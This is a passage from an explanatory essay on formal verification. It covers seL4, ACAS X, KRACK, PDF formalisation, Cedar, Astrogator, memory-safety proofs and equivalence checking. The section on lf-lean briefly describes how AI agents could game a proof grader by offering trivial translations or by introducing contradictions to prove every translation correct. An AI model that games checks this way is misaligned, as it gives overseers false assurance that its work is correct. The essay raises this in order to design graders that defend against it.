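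### What the seL4 proofs assume

The proof covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems. The others are boot code, which sets up the kernel when the computer starts. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists this and the project's other assumptions:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct |
| Hardware | It works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it |
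| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly, without side effects on its own behaviour |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a correct initial state |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | People found all the conditions that have to hold, and stated them correctly |
| Devices that write directly to memory | They are absent or behave properly |
| Information channels | The hardware model includes all of them (for confidentiality only) |

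In 2009 the list also included the C compiler. The team has since proved that the machine code matches the C code, which removes the need to trust the compiler on supported processors. The page also mentions two assumptions of a different kind, that the logic is consistent and that the proof assistant checked this proof correctly. It advises worried readers to consider the other assumptions first.

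The project acknowledges that the assumption about information channels is false. The models do not represent time, so they cannot describe a program that obtains a secret by measuring how long something takes, just as a model of a queue's length cannot describe the order of its items. The theorem still holds for the channels in the model. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core. Work on timing channels and multiple cores is under way.

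The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code, while people have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is the project's own account, but it fits what Fonseca and colleagues found in other verified systems. Keeping the proofs up to date also takes continuing work, since they now run to 1.3 million lines, according to the project's *Fact Sheet*.

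### Avoiding collisions between aircraft

ACAS X is a system from the US Federal Aviation Administration that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It chooses its advice using a large table. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) explains that the table defines 29,212,664 regions in a five-dimensional space, giving at least half a trillion cases, which makes direct verification infeasible. Jeannin and colleagues therefore left the table out, modelled only how aircraft move, and proved in which situations a given piece of advice is safe.

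*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) models two approaching aircraft from the side, in a single vertical plane. The space that an aircraft has to keep clear is shaped like a hockey puck, so it looks like a rectangle from the side.

A simplified case with made-up numbers shows what a *safe region* is. Suppose another aircraft is at the same height and approaching at 500 feet per second, and the two must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The advice is to climb. The pilot takes five seconds to react and then climbs at 25 feet per second. There are two ways to state when this is safe:

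```
implicit:   at every future moment, the aircraft are more than 500 feet
            apart horizontally or more than 100 feet apart vertically

explicit:   the other aircraft is now more than 5,000 feet away
```

If the other aircraft starts 5,000 feet away, it comes within 500 feet after nine seconds. By then the pilot has been climbing for four seconds and has gained exactly 100 feet, so any greater starting distance is safe. Proving that the implicit and explicit versions agree lets people use the implicit one to recognise what they want and the explicit one to check a particular situation. Both versions depend on a world assumption about the pilot's reaction time, and a reaction time of six seconds would raise the distance to 5,500 feet.

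For the first of the real models, *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a theorem of this form, with the names slightly changed here:

```
init ∧ safe  →  [ ((advisory; ?safe  ∪  skip); acc; motion)* ] no_collision
```

The expression in square brackets describes a loop. In each round, the system either issues new advice, which must pass the test "safe", or leaves the old advice in place. The pilot then adjusts the climb or descent, and the aircraft move. The theorem states that if the starting conditions hold and the first advice is safe, the aircraft never collide, however many rounds the loop runs.

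Applying the theorem to the real ACAS X requires showing that the system's advice always passes the test. Jeannin and colleagues compared their regions with a version still in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with the safety theorem. The refinement fails in those cases, so the theorem does not cover that version. The aircraft would not necessarily collide, because "safe" in this model means that the pilot will never need further advice, and a system that gives poor advice may still correct it in time. The comparison gives engineers specific situations to investigate.

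Proving the original regions took people hundreds of hours, and the 2022 paper presents a method for generating explicit formulas automatically. The 2021 paper changes the model so that the other aircraft makes its own decisions and may get in the way, perhaps out of confusion. Its theorems need fewer assumptions about the other pilot, so they apply to more real encounters.

### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

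The proofs about WPA2's key exchange also used a simplified model. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that the model did not specify when a device should install the key, so the proofs remained true despite the 2017 KRACK attack.

A device that installs a key for the second time therefore does nothing at all as far as such a model is concerned. The mapped run is one that the model allows, so no proof about the model could have revealed the problem. A few more lines are enough to represent it, if we treat the nonce as a counter:

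```
install(k):   key becomes k; counter becomes 0
send:         counter becomes counter + 1; encrypt with key and counter

property:     no two messages use the same key with the same counter
```

The property fails after four steps. The device installs k, sends a message, installs k again and sends another, and both messages use k with the counter at 1. A tool would find this almost immediately, but only after somebody had decided to include the time of installation.

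Vanhoef and Piessens, who discovered the attack, found in a follow-up paper, *Release the Kraken* (2018), that attackers could still make devices reinstall keys in other ways. One method combined messages from the key exchange with messages from Wi-Fi's sleep mode, so a model of the exchange alone would have missed it too. The researchers concluded that preventing reinstallation was harder than expected and that a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard would help. Some flaws were in particular devices, which accepted repeated messages or installed a key improperly. Ruling those out would also require showing that each device refines the model.

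## Which domains can be formalised

Vanhoef and Piessens wanted a formal model of the Wi-Fi standard, which assumes that somebody could write one. Mike Dodds of Galois, a company that applies formal methods for industry and government, doubts that such models can be written for most software and explains why in the company's *Specifications Don't Exist*.

Dodds imagines aliens who will spare humanity only if it produces a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. He thinks enough money would make this possible, because people have already verified a compiler and know what a compiler should do. If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, he thinks humanity would be lost, because nobody could formally specify what a browser is. He believes that outside a few domains "no precise and coherent specification can be written".

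According to Dodds, the most useful formal specifications tend to have five characteristics:

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | People can write the specification using fairly simple mathematics |
| Easy to reason about | People can understand the system by studying the specification |
| Encapsulated | The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there |
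| Broadly agreed upon | Designers and users think the system should match the specification |
| Stable under change | The specification changes little when the system does |

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and very small kernels like seL4 fit this description well and are also the main successes of formal verification. The hospital's privacy rule has the first characteristic, since it takes one line to state, but people would argue about who belongs to the care team and might change the answer every year.

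Dodds's pessimism comes partly from his experience with clients. One client, asked for a specification of a huge system, might produce two slides, and another might produce a 7,000-page document. When Galois finds that the system does something different, the client says that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. Writing a new specification with the client goes no better, because the client has never thought about most of the situations that a formal specification has to cover. On those situations the client has no settled intent to formalise, just as the user had no view on lists with repeated numbers.

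### Several years on PDF

Dodds's main example is PDF, the common document format. It looks like a good candidate for formalisation because it has an official standard, an industry body that maintains it and a huge supply of examples. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme called SafeDocs to make electronic documents safer to open. Attackers can hide malicious content in a file by exploiting rules that programs interpret differently. DARPA (2023) describes the PDF standard as 1,000 pages of English that rely on more than 70 other documents.

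Galois spent several years of the programme formalising PDF in DaeDaLus, a language it had built for describing data formats. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes an ambiguity in the PDF standard that the team noticed while trying to simplify their formal definition. A PDF can store a small image directly in the content of a page, with its width under either the full name "Width" or the abbreviation "W". Since the first version of PDF in 1993, the standard had not specified what to do if an image had both, with different values.

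A published test file contains eight images that would all look the same in a viewer that always preferred abbreviations to full names. Six prominent viewers displayed the file in very different ways, and individual viewers did not always treat full names and abbreviations consistently.

There were several reasonable ways to fix the standard:

```
reject:        an image with both names is not valid PDF
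last:          use whichever value comes later in the file
full name:     always use "Width"
abbreviation:  always use "W"
```

All four are precise and easy to formalise, so mathematics could not settle the question. The PDF Association, the industry body, discussed it and chose the abbreviation. Galois concludes that the best fix for a standard is usually simple to state and close to what many programs already do.

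The files themselves were a bigger problem. People who can't open a PDF tend to blame their PDF reader, so the makers of these readers try to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. This makes it hard to tell by opening a file whether it is valid. Robinson (2020), in *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers*, warns that a parser may accept a file that breaks the rules or reject one that follows them, and suggests comparing the error messages of many parsers.

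Experts can still classify the clearer cases. For one SafeDocs exercise, they assembled 100,001 good files and 100,001 bad ones, as Robinson, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *Statistical detection of format dialects using the weighted Dowker complex*. The good files included some with errors that had only one sensible correction. But Dodds reports that experts can't say whether most files in a large collection of PDFs are good or bad.

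By the end of the project, in his account, the formal specification described neither how existing PDF readers behave nor how they should. Existing readers disagree with one another, so it could not match them all. To define correct behaviour, someone would have had to decide how to handle all the doubtful files, and there was no consensus on that.

DARPA gives a more favourable account of the programme, reporting that by June 2023 its participants had proposed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard, of which the international standards body had approved 88. They had also produced the Arlington PDF Model, a definition of PDF's data objects that people and machines can read. *Daedalus*, by Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues, describes a PDF parser that Galois built with the PDF Association. Testers attacked it along with several others, and it was the only one in which they found no defects. So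 the project produced a good parser even though it failed to produce a specification that everyone could accept.

### Message formats

Formalisation has gone much better for the messages that computers exchange over networks. A *domain-specific language* is a language designed for one subject, with a vocabulary to match. One called 3D describes how the bytes of a message are arranged. In plain words, a description might look like this:

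```
length:    one byte, with a value of at most 32
payload:   exactly as many bytes as "length" states
```

Suppose an attacker sends a message that gives its payload length as 200 bytes but contains only three. A hand-written parser that doesn't check this length might read another 197 bytes of whatever came next in memory, which could include passwords. The EverParse tool turns the 3D description into a parser in C or Rust, with a proof that the parser follows the description and uses memory safely. A programmer who needs a parser for a new format only has to describe the format.

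Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which several AI agents translate the English documents that define internet protocols into 3D descriptions. A tool generates test messages from each draft, and the agents use the test results to improve the draft. The system has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including those for DNS, which computers use to look up internet addresses.

The remaining risk is that the description is wrong. In some formats the length includes the length byte itself. If the description above were for such a format, the verified parser would try to read one byte too many in every message. Engineers would probably find this mistake as soon as they tried the parser on real messages, but a mistake in a rarely used field could go unnoticed for much longer.

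A language like 3D also describes only the layout of messages, not what a device does after reading them. A device could parse every message in the Wi-Fi key exchange correctly and still install the same key twice.

### Access rules

Cedar is a language from Amazon for rules about who may do what in an application. The hospital's privacy rule might look like this in Cedar, with a second rule for employees whose accounts are suspended:

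```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal in resource.careTeam };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.suspended };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and the "resource" is the record. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does. Someone who adds a "forbid" rule can therefore be sure, without reading the other rules, that it won't give anybody new access.

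Cedar's designers left out loops, which make programs hard to analyse automatically. As a result, a tool can translate a set of rules into a formula and use a solver to answer questions about every possible request. For example, before changing the rules, an administrator can check whether the new version allows anything the old one refused. If the change removes the second rule above, the solver can produce an example, such as a suspended doctor reading the record of a patient in their care.

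For an ordinary program, answering the same question might require a long proof, and no tool can answer it for all programs. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* lists Cedar among several projects that have benefited from verification in Lean.

Cedar's restrictions also limit what its rules can express. Each decision depends only on the request and the data that comes with it, so Cedar cannot count how many records a doctor has opened today. To limit doctors to 50 records a day, the application has to keep the count and pass it to Cedar. The guarantee then depends on the count being right, as well as on the application calling Cedar before it opens any record.

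### Specifications in near-English

Both 3D and Cedar are for programmers. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed a language for people who may not know how to program. Its subject is Ansible, a system that administrators use to set up many computers from one central computer, called the controller. The user describes a task in English, and the system is meant to show the user a formal version, called a query, to approve:

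```
request:  Move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt

query:    move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
          to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The query reads almost like the request, but its words have fixed meanings. "Remote", for example, means the computer the administrator is setting up. A language model then writes an Ansible program for the task, and a verifier called Astrogator checks whether the program does what the query requires.

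A separate knowledge base holds the details that users are unlikely to know. On the Debian operating system, for example, the right package for the software library numpy is called "python3-numpy", while Red Hat's system accepts several names. If a query to install numpy contained the package name, a user could easily approve the wrong one. With the knowledge base, the query can just say "numpy", but the user has to trust whoever filled in the names.

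Users still have to specify anything that depends on what they want. "Copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" could mean copying it within the remote computer, or in either direction between that computer and the controller. The researchers meant the first, but all six language models they tried wrote programs that copied the file from the controller. In the formal language, the user can write "remote" or "controller" before each path.

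The researchers tested the verifier on 21 tasks, for which the six models wrote 1,260 programs. They judged whether a program was correct mostly by running it on virtual machines.

| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 | 57 |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 | 856 |

About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs. The share of accepted programs that are correct depends heavily on how good the models are. If half the programs had been correct and the verifier's error rates had stayed the same, about 92% of the accepted ones would have been correct.

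Astrogator accepted some incorrect programs and rejected some correct ones. It rejected 57 correct programs, 39 of them because its model of the system was too simple. Usually the model allowed only one of several right answers. For example, one task was to set a variable called LC_ALL to "C" permanently. Astrogator accepted the line only without quotation marks, so it rejected 22 of the 27 correct programs, although the line also works with quotation marks.

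Of the 70 incorrect programs Astrogator accepted, 49 were for a task that involved copying a file within the remote computer. These programs typically copied the file from the controller instead, which would give the right result if the controller had an identical file in the same place. Astrogator reports such assumptions so that a user can reject them, but in the experiment the researchers accepted every program that matched the query, whatever it assumed.

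Another seven programs did more than the user wanted. For example, some always restarted a computer when the task was to restart it if necessary. Astrogator accepted them because it lets a program take actions that are not in the query. It has to allow some of these, since a program may need to create a folder before it can put a file there. But this means no query can rule out unwanted side effects. Councilman and colleagues suggest treating "if the file does not exist, create it" as if it also required leaving an existing file alone.

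The researchers wrote all 21 queries themselves and did not test whether users could spot a wrong one. The experiment is decent evidence that the verifier works, but not direct evidence that people without programming knowledge can check a specification if it looks enough like English, which is the idea behind the language.

### Outside the vocabulary

A domain-specific language cannot express anything outside its vocabulary. Astrogator's language covers files, software packages and user accounts, so an administrator cannot use it to ask for a change to a firewall. The verifier compares a computer's state before and after a program runs, so the language would need a new kind of statement to express a requirement about the time in between, such as a website staying online during an upgrade.

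The verifier can also handle only a limited set of commands. Ansible programs can run commands from the shell, a much more general language that Astrogator cannot analyse. The researchers told the models not to use shell commands, but 130 programs did. Astrogator rejected all of them, including some that passed the tests.

People can always extend a language, but they have to define each new word and make the tools handle it. The more a language can express, the harder it tends to be to analyse automatically. For instance, if Cedar gained unrestricted loops, no tool could answer every question about its rules. Councilman and colleagues doubt that their approach would work for a general language like Python. They expect a query language for Python would either leave out much of what people want or fill up with technical details.

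A less obvious danger is that users will settle for the closest thing they can express. Suppose an administrator wants only the accounts department to be able to read a file, but the language can describe only the file's owner. The administrator might make the head of accounts the owner. The query would then be clear and the proof correct, but a later reader could not tell that the administrator had wanted something else.

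### Domain, agreement or tools

The general subject does not determine whether people can formalise something, since PDF and DNS messages are both data formats. Size and complexity matter, since PDF is far more complicated than a DNS message. But CSV, a simple format for tables that separates values with commas or similar marks, also causes trouble. Robinson and colleagues cite research that found 39 valid dialects of it. Any one of them would be easy to specify, but a program often can't determine which dialect a CSV file uses.

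Better tools have made it possible to formalise more domains. Dodds acknowledges that the systems on his list are easy to specify only with today's tools, which took half a century to develop. Older format notations could not describe PDF, where one part of a file can determine how to read another, and DaeDaLus was built to handle this. But Galois could not have relied on any tool to decide whether "Width" or "W" should take priority.

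Agreement seems to explain more of the difference. Cedar's designers were creating a new language, so they could decide what its rules meant. The seL4 team could change either the kernel or its specification when the two didn't match. Anyone who specifies PDF has to deal with about 30 years of existing files and around 60 viewers made by different organisations.

This suggests that Dodds overstates his case when he says that no precise and coherent specification can be written. Somebody could write one for PDF by declaring that one viewer is always right, or by rejecting every file that breaks the standard, but few people would accept either. The 88 approved clarifications show that people can agree on individual questions, but the process is slow. The current version of the standard, PDF 2.0, originally took over nine years to produce.

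People who want different things sometimes need different specifications. A military network might reasonably reject any PDF that is not clearly valid. An archive preserving government records cannot reject a document from 1998 just because the software that created it had a bug. According to DARPA's *Safe Documents*, SafeDocs accommodated users like the military network by looking for simpler, safer subsets of existing formats. A formal definition of such a subset can be complete and precise, as long as its users don't need the files it excludes.

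Browsers and word processors are even harder to formalise, because their makers keep adding features, and people who agree on what last year's version should do may still disagree about this year's. Dodds is probably right that nobody will produce a complete specification of Chrome that its users and developers accept. But that is mostly because people disagree about what it should do and it changes quickly, and both problems are much smaller for the parts of a browser with a narrow job, such as its cryptographic library.

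### Partial specifications

A specification can be useful without being complete. To prove that a browser never lets one website read the passwords saved for another, people need definitions of "website", "saved password" and "read", and a model of the code that handles passwords, but they don't need to define "browser". The proof wouldn't cover whether pages display correctly, but it would still be useful to a bank's customers. Specifying some properties, such as the absence of memory errors, takes hardly any knowledge of the domain.

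At the end of his essay, Dodds similarly calls a test case a limited, partial specification whose great advantage is that it is useful immediately. Computer Things also argues that a single test can be a specification, for example that the largest number in the list 1, 3, 2 must be 3. Even a team that disagrees about what the largest number in an empty list should be is likely to accept that requirement.

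Partial specifications also suit the way companies spend money. In Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods*, Dodds explains that a large proof project typically delivers little until somebody proves the main theorem, by which time the client has paid for most of the project. A few tests, by contrast, can find a few bugs on the first day. Wayne reckons that going from 95% correct to 99% takes far more work than going from 85% to 95%. Brooker (2026) recommends extending a specification step by step as the software develops, with people deciding what to do when requirements conflict. This lets a team start with the behaviour everyone agrees on and leave disputed cases until somebody needs an answer.

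The main drawback of a partial specification is that people may forget how much it leaves out. When Galois verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, AWS LibCrypto, it provided a page of 30 or 40 caveats about what the proofs meant. Dodds describes how such caveats tend to disappear inside a client's organisation. The engineers simplify them for their managers, the managers pass on only the results, and eventually the publicity department announces that the system has no bugs. Nobody intends to deceive anyone, but when a bug turns up outside the scope of the proof, the client feels misled.

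## Using a general property or an existing program as the specification

Memory safety is probably the most widely reusable partial specification, because it means the same thing for a web browser as for a payroll system. People who already have a program they are happy with can also avoid writing a new specification by requiring its replacement to behave the same way.

### Memory safety

A running program keeps its data in numbered locations called addresses. When it needs space, it asks for a block of addresses, and it gives the block back when it has finished. Each read or write is meant for one particular block. The program is memory-safe if every read and write stays inside its block and happens while the program still holds that block:

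```
∀ a ∈ accesses:
    held(block(a), time(a))
  ∧ start(block(a)) ≤ address(a)
  ∧ address(a) + size(a) ≤ end(block(a))
```

Here block(a) is the block that access a is meant for, and the block's end is the first address after it. Requiring only that each access fall inside some block the program holds would be too weak, because a program could then read past the end of a picture into a password stored next to it.

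The definition of memory safety mentions blocks, addresses and times, but no pictures or passwords. Its domain is the computer, so once people have formalised a processor or a programming language, they can state memory safety for every program that uses it. The hospital's domain theory saved reading only after it had been used for several properties of one system, whereas this one can be used for thousands of systems. astrangeattractor writes in *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* that formal verification will often mean proving that software is free of certain kinds of bug, such as memory errors.

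But a property that doesn't depend on a program's purpose can't detect a program that does the wrong thing. Suppose a bank's software moves money like this:

```
pay(from, to, amount):
    balance[from] := balance[from] − amount
    balance[to]   := balance[to] + amount
```

Alice owes Bob 20, but a programmer has mistakenly written `pay(bob, alice, 20)`, which takes 20 from Bob instead of paying him. The program is still memory-safe, because both accounts exist and so every access is inside the table of balances.

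A proof of memory safety can also miss a security flaw, such as the one described in TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues*. The affected program had one setting that made clients prove their identity and another that was supposed to delay the check. With both switched on, the program skipped the check altogether, and nobody noticed for more than two decades.

Researchers at Anthropic measured how much knowing the rule a program should follow helps a model find bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that they collected 21 known logic bugs, which break rules that depend on a program's purpose. Given only the source code, the model Claude Mythos 5 found 11 of them with its best method. When the researchers also supplied the broken rule, the same method found 20, and another found all 21. The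 rule also indicates where to look, which may explain part of the improvement. The result of 11 may overstate how well the model finds bugs from code alone, because Anthropic's recent models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing any code.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (22 October 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a verification company. Tom Smith puts the proofs at 180 million lines (*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests popular open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it fail.

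To fuzz a library, somebody writes a short test program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. The news outlet RBC-Ukraine reports that Claude turned these existing tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a property of roughly this form:

```
∀ input:  size(input) < 64 MB  →  the test program exits normally
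```

"Exits normally" means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a check in the code, such as "balance ≥ 0", that stops the program if the condition is false. The property therefore needs no new description of what a library is for, but it includes any assertions the programmers had already written. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing can only ever try a tiny fraction of them.

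Claude wrote the proofs about instructions for RISC-V, a processor design, and the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked them. Working on compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but the proofs then rely on formal models of the processor and Linux.

RBC-Ukraine reports that the work uncovered hundreds of hidden bugs. In one, a counter could drop too low and cause a write outside the permitted range during decompression. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. The bugs also included a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular parser, and a logic error that let people bypass a restriction on loading files. Claude repaired bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

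Anthropic points out that each guarantee covers only the stated property, inputs and assumptions. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their library code in a single RISC-V file. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so the theorems do not cover their compiled copies of these libraries. The 239 tests average about two per library. An application that calls a function no test reaches, or calls the functions in a different order from the tests, gets no guarantee.

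The authors report these results about their own model and method, and outsiders still need to review the specifications and the models of RISC-V and Linux.

Unverified code outside the proof can also cause memory errors. In an experiment described on kirancodes.me, Claude fuzzed a compression library verified in Lean, running it more than 105 million times. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, quotes the experiment as finding no memory errors in the library's own code and two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

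### Requiring the same behaviour as an older program

Programmers often rewrite software without wanting to change what it does. They may want it to run faster or on a different processor, or they may need it in a newer language. The specification can then be a single line:

```
∀ x:  new(x) = old(x)
```

Nobody has to explain what x means or why the old program treats it as it does. The statement would be the same length even if the old program had a million lines.

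People usually test this kind of agreement instead of proving it. In *An x86-64 backend for raven-uxn* (2026), Keeter had an AI agent adapt a program written for ARM processors to the processors in most PCs. He declared success after the fuzzer ran for 60 seconds without finding a fault. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system with two programs for checking cryptographic proofs, a slow reference version in Lean and a fast C++ version for daily use. The two agreed on every test, but the team does not promise that the code, the Lean protocol and the paper all match.

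Extensive testing can miss a disagreement between two versions of a function if they differ only on extreme inputs. Lean has a function that extracts part of a string, with both a logical definition and a faster compiled version. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that when someone asked for one byte at an extremely large position, the definition gave an empty string and the compiled version gave the whole string. Anyone who used both in one proof could derive a contradiction, and from it prove any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

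### Generating the theorem automatically

Because the statement has the same form for every program, a tool can write it. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, published in February 2026, Jason Gross and colleagues used such a tool, rocq-dove, to translate the 1,276 statements in a textbook called *Logical Foundations* from Rocq into Lean. Each translation went through five steps:

1. The tool read the Rocq source and generated a theorem that any correct translation has to satisfy.
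2. An AI agent wrote a translation in Lean.
3. Another tool converted the Lean back into Rocq, so that both versions were in the same logic.
4. The agent wrote a proof that the converted version was equivalent to the original.
5. A grader checked that the proof was valid, that it proved the generated theorem and that it added no unsupported assumptions.

The difficult part was defining "equivalent". Strict equality would be too strict, because Rocq treats two identical definitions of a type in different files as different types. The team instead required a pair of conversions that undo each other:

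```
from(to(x)) = x        to(from(y)) = y

f′ translates f   :=   ∀ x:  to(f(x)) = f′(to(x))
```

If f doubles a number, for example, then doubling and converting must give the same result as converting and doubling.

This definition is too weak for logical statements. Any two true statements in Lean count as equivalent under it, so "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". The team therefore also required the translation to match the structure of the original, so that an agent has to translate a statement part by part. The grader also has to stop agents from introducing contradictions when they fill in details that the source leaves open. If the source only assumes that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, an agent could define them as an empty set, keep the assumptions, and use the contradiction to prove every translation correct.

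The AI agents translated and verified 1,237 statements (97%) without help. The other 39 were held up by six very hard ones. People spent about 15 hours on those six, and the agents then finished the rest. About 6,000 lines of Rocq became 25,000 lines of Lean with 215,000 lines of proof. Over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones, and no agent succeeded when it attempted more than nine dependencies at once. The team therefore let agents build on translations that had already passed.

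Theorem estimates that the job would have taken people 2.75 person-years, and claims a 350-fold speed-up. But the 15 hours exclude the time spent building rocq-dove, the grader and the software that ran the agents. The estimate also relies on the typical pace of projects such as seL4, which may be a poor guide to textbook exercises. The work of building the tools matters less as people translate more code, which is the method's main attraction. People review one definition of equivalence and the tool applies it to every program, so a mistake in that definition would affect every translation.

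Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who led lf-lean, also co-wrote the 123-library study, so much of the evidence for both approaches comes from the same people.

### Inheriting the old program's mistakes

If the old program lets a customer withdraw −100 and so increase their balance, the new one has to allow it too. A programmer who fixes the mistake can no longer prove that the two programs are equivalent. The 21 logic bugs in Anthropic's experiment illustrate this. The researchers counted a bug as found when an input made the repaired program give a different result from the original, and any such input shows that the two programs are not equivalent.

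The theorem can make an exception:

```
∀ x:  ¬ mistake(x)  →  new(x) = old(x)
```

Somebody then has to define "mistake" and specify what should happen instead, which is some of the work that using the old program was supposed to save. A list of these exceptions may still be far shorter than a full specification. Sometimes people want to keep the mistakes because other software depends on them.

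A program that worked well in one setting can be the wrong standard in another. Engineers copied guidance code from the Ariane 4 rocket to Ariane 5 to save money. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour repérer des bugs dans des logiciels sensibles* describes how the code failed to convert a number from the new rocket's sensors into the smaller format it used, and the rocket exploded 36 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. Proving the copy equivalent to the original would have been trivial, but it would not have exposed the problem, because the code relied on assumptions about its surroundings that no longer held on Ariane 5.

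### What counts as the same behaviour

The functions in *Logical Foundations* always finish, and only their results matter. Ordinary programs also take time, report errors and change files, so anyone stating an equivalence theorem has to choose which of these it covers.

Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters. The old version compares all eight before it answers, and an optimised version stops at the first wrong letter. They give the same answer to every guess, so the simple theorem holds. But an attacker who can measure the time precisely can tell how many letters at the start are right, and then needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion. The theorem needs a separate condition that the running time must not depend on the password. Requiring both versions to take the same time would forbid every optimisation.

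Errors raise a similar problem. If the old program crashes on an empty list, strict equivalence requires the new one to crash too. Comparing the programs only on inputs where the old one finishes normally allows the new one to fix the crash, but also allows it to delete the user's files on an empty list. If the old program reads outside its memory, its result may depend on whatever is stored there, so there may be no definite behaviour to preserve. It therefore makes sense to prove memory safety before equivalence.

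Results can differ harmlessly too. Computers round fractions, so in the usual format (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A faster program that adds numbers in a different order will fail an exact comparison. Someone has to decide how large a difference is acceptable, which depends on whether the numbers are pixel colours or radiation doses.

### How much of safety this covers

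Memory safety blocks a large class of attacks. If hospital software is memory-safe, an attacker cannot use an overflow to read patients' records, but the software could still show every record to every employee. Similarly, a messaging app that never crashes might still send every message unencrypted. To verify the Signal app's compiled encryption library, a team at Google DeepMind and its AI agents first drafted specifications of the cryptography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

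Equivalence can cover properties that depend on a program's purpose, but only those the old program already has. If the old hospital software kept outsiders away from records, an equivalent version will too, even if nobody wrote the rule down. If somebody has proved the rule for the old version, the proof carries over, much as it does with refinement. This is a good reason to keep a short, readable but slow version of important software and prove the fast version equivalent to it.

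Theorem expects equivalence to be useful well beyond translation, because much of the work of adding a feature consists of changes that preserve existing behaviour. That seems right for the parts that stay the same. If the hospital lets patients read their records online, a proof of equivalence can guarantee that doctors' access has not changed. But it can't settle whether a parent may read a teenager's record, because the old program has no behaviour to compare with.

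## Testing a specification against what people meant

Lahiri notes that users are the only oracle for a specification, meaning that only they can tell whether it is right. For example, only the hospital can decide whether a parent may read a teenager's record. But users cannot check every possible input-output pair, so every automatic check uses a stand-in for them, such as a set of tests, an existing program or a written requirement.

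Let K be the set of pairs that the stand-in approves. As before, J is the set that people would accept, and A is the set that the specification accepts. A check can find pairs on which A and K differ. If K matches J on such a pair, the specification has a mistake. If it doesn't, the difference is a false alarm. The check finds nothing where A and K agree, even if both are wrong.

### Known answers and altered ones

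Programmers often write tests before they have a program, and each test gives an input and its correct output. Lahiri's 2024 method first requires the specification to accept every test. A tool then replaces each correct output with up to five altered ones, and the specification's score is the share of the altered outputs it rejects.

The specification for the elements that two lists share, which reviewers had labelled "strong", looks like this for input lists a and b and result r:

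```
from both:    ∀ x:     x ∈ r  →  (x ∈ a ∧ x ∈ b)
no repeats:   ∀ i, j:  0 ≤ i < j < |r|  →  r[i] ≠ r[j]
```

For the lists 3, 4, 5, 6 and 5, 7, 4, 10, the correct result is 4, 5. The table shows five altered results, of which the last two are made up to complete the set:

| Result | Correct? | With → | With ↔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Yes | Accepted | Accepted |
| 4 | No | Accepted | Rejected |
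| 5 | No | Accepted | Rejected |
| 6 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4, 5, 9 | No | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4, 8, 5 | No | Rejected | Rejected |

The specification with "implies" rejects three of the five wrong results and scores 0.6, the same score Lahiri's tool gave it. Changing "implies" to "if and only if" raises the score to 1, because r must then contain every shared element.

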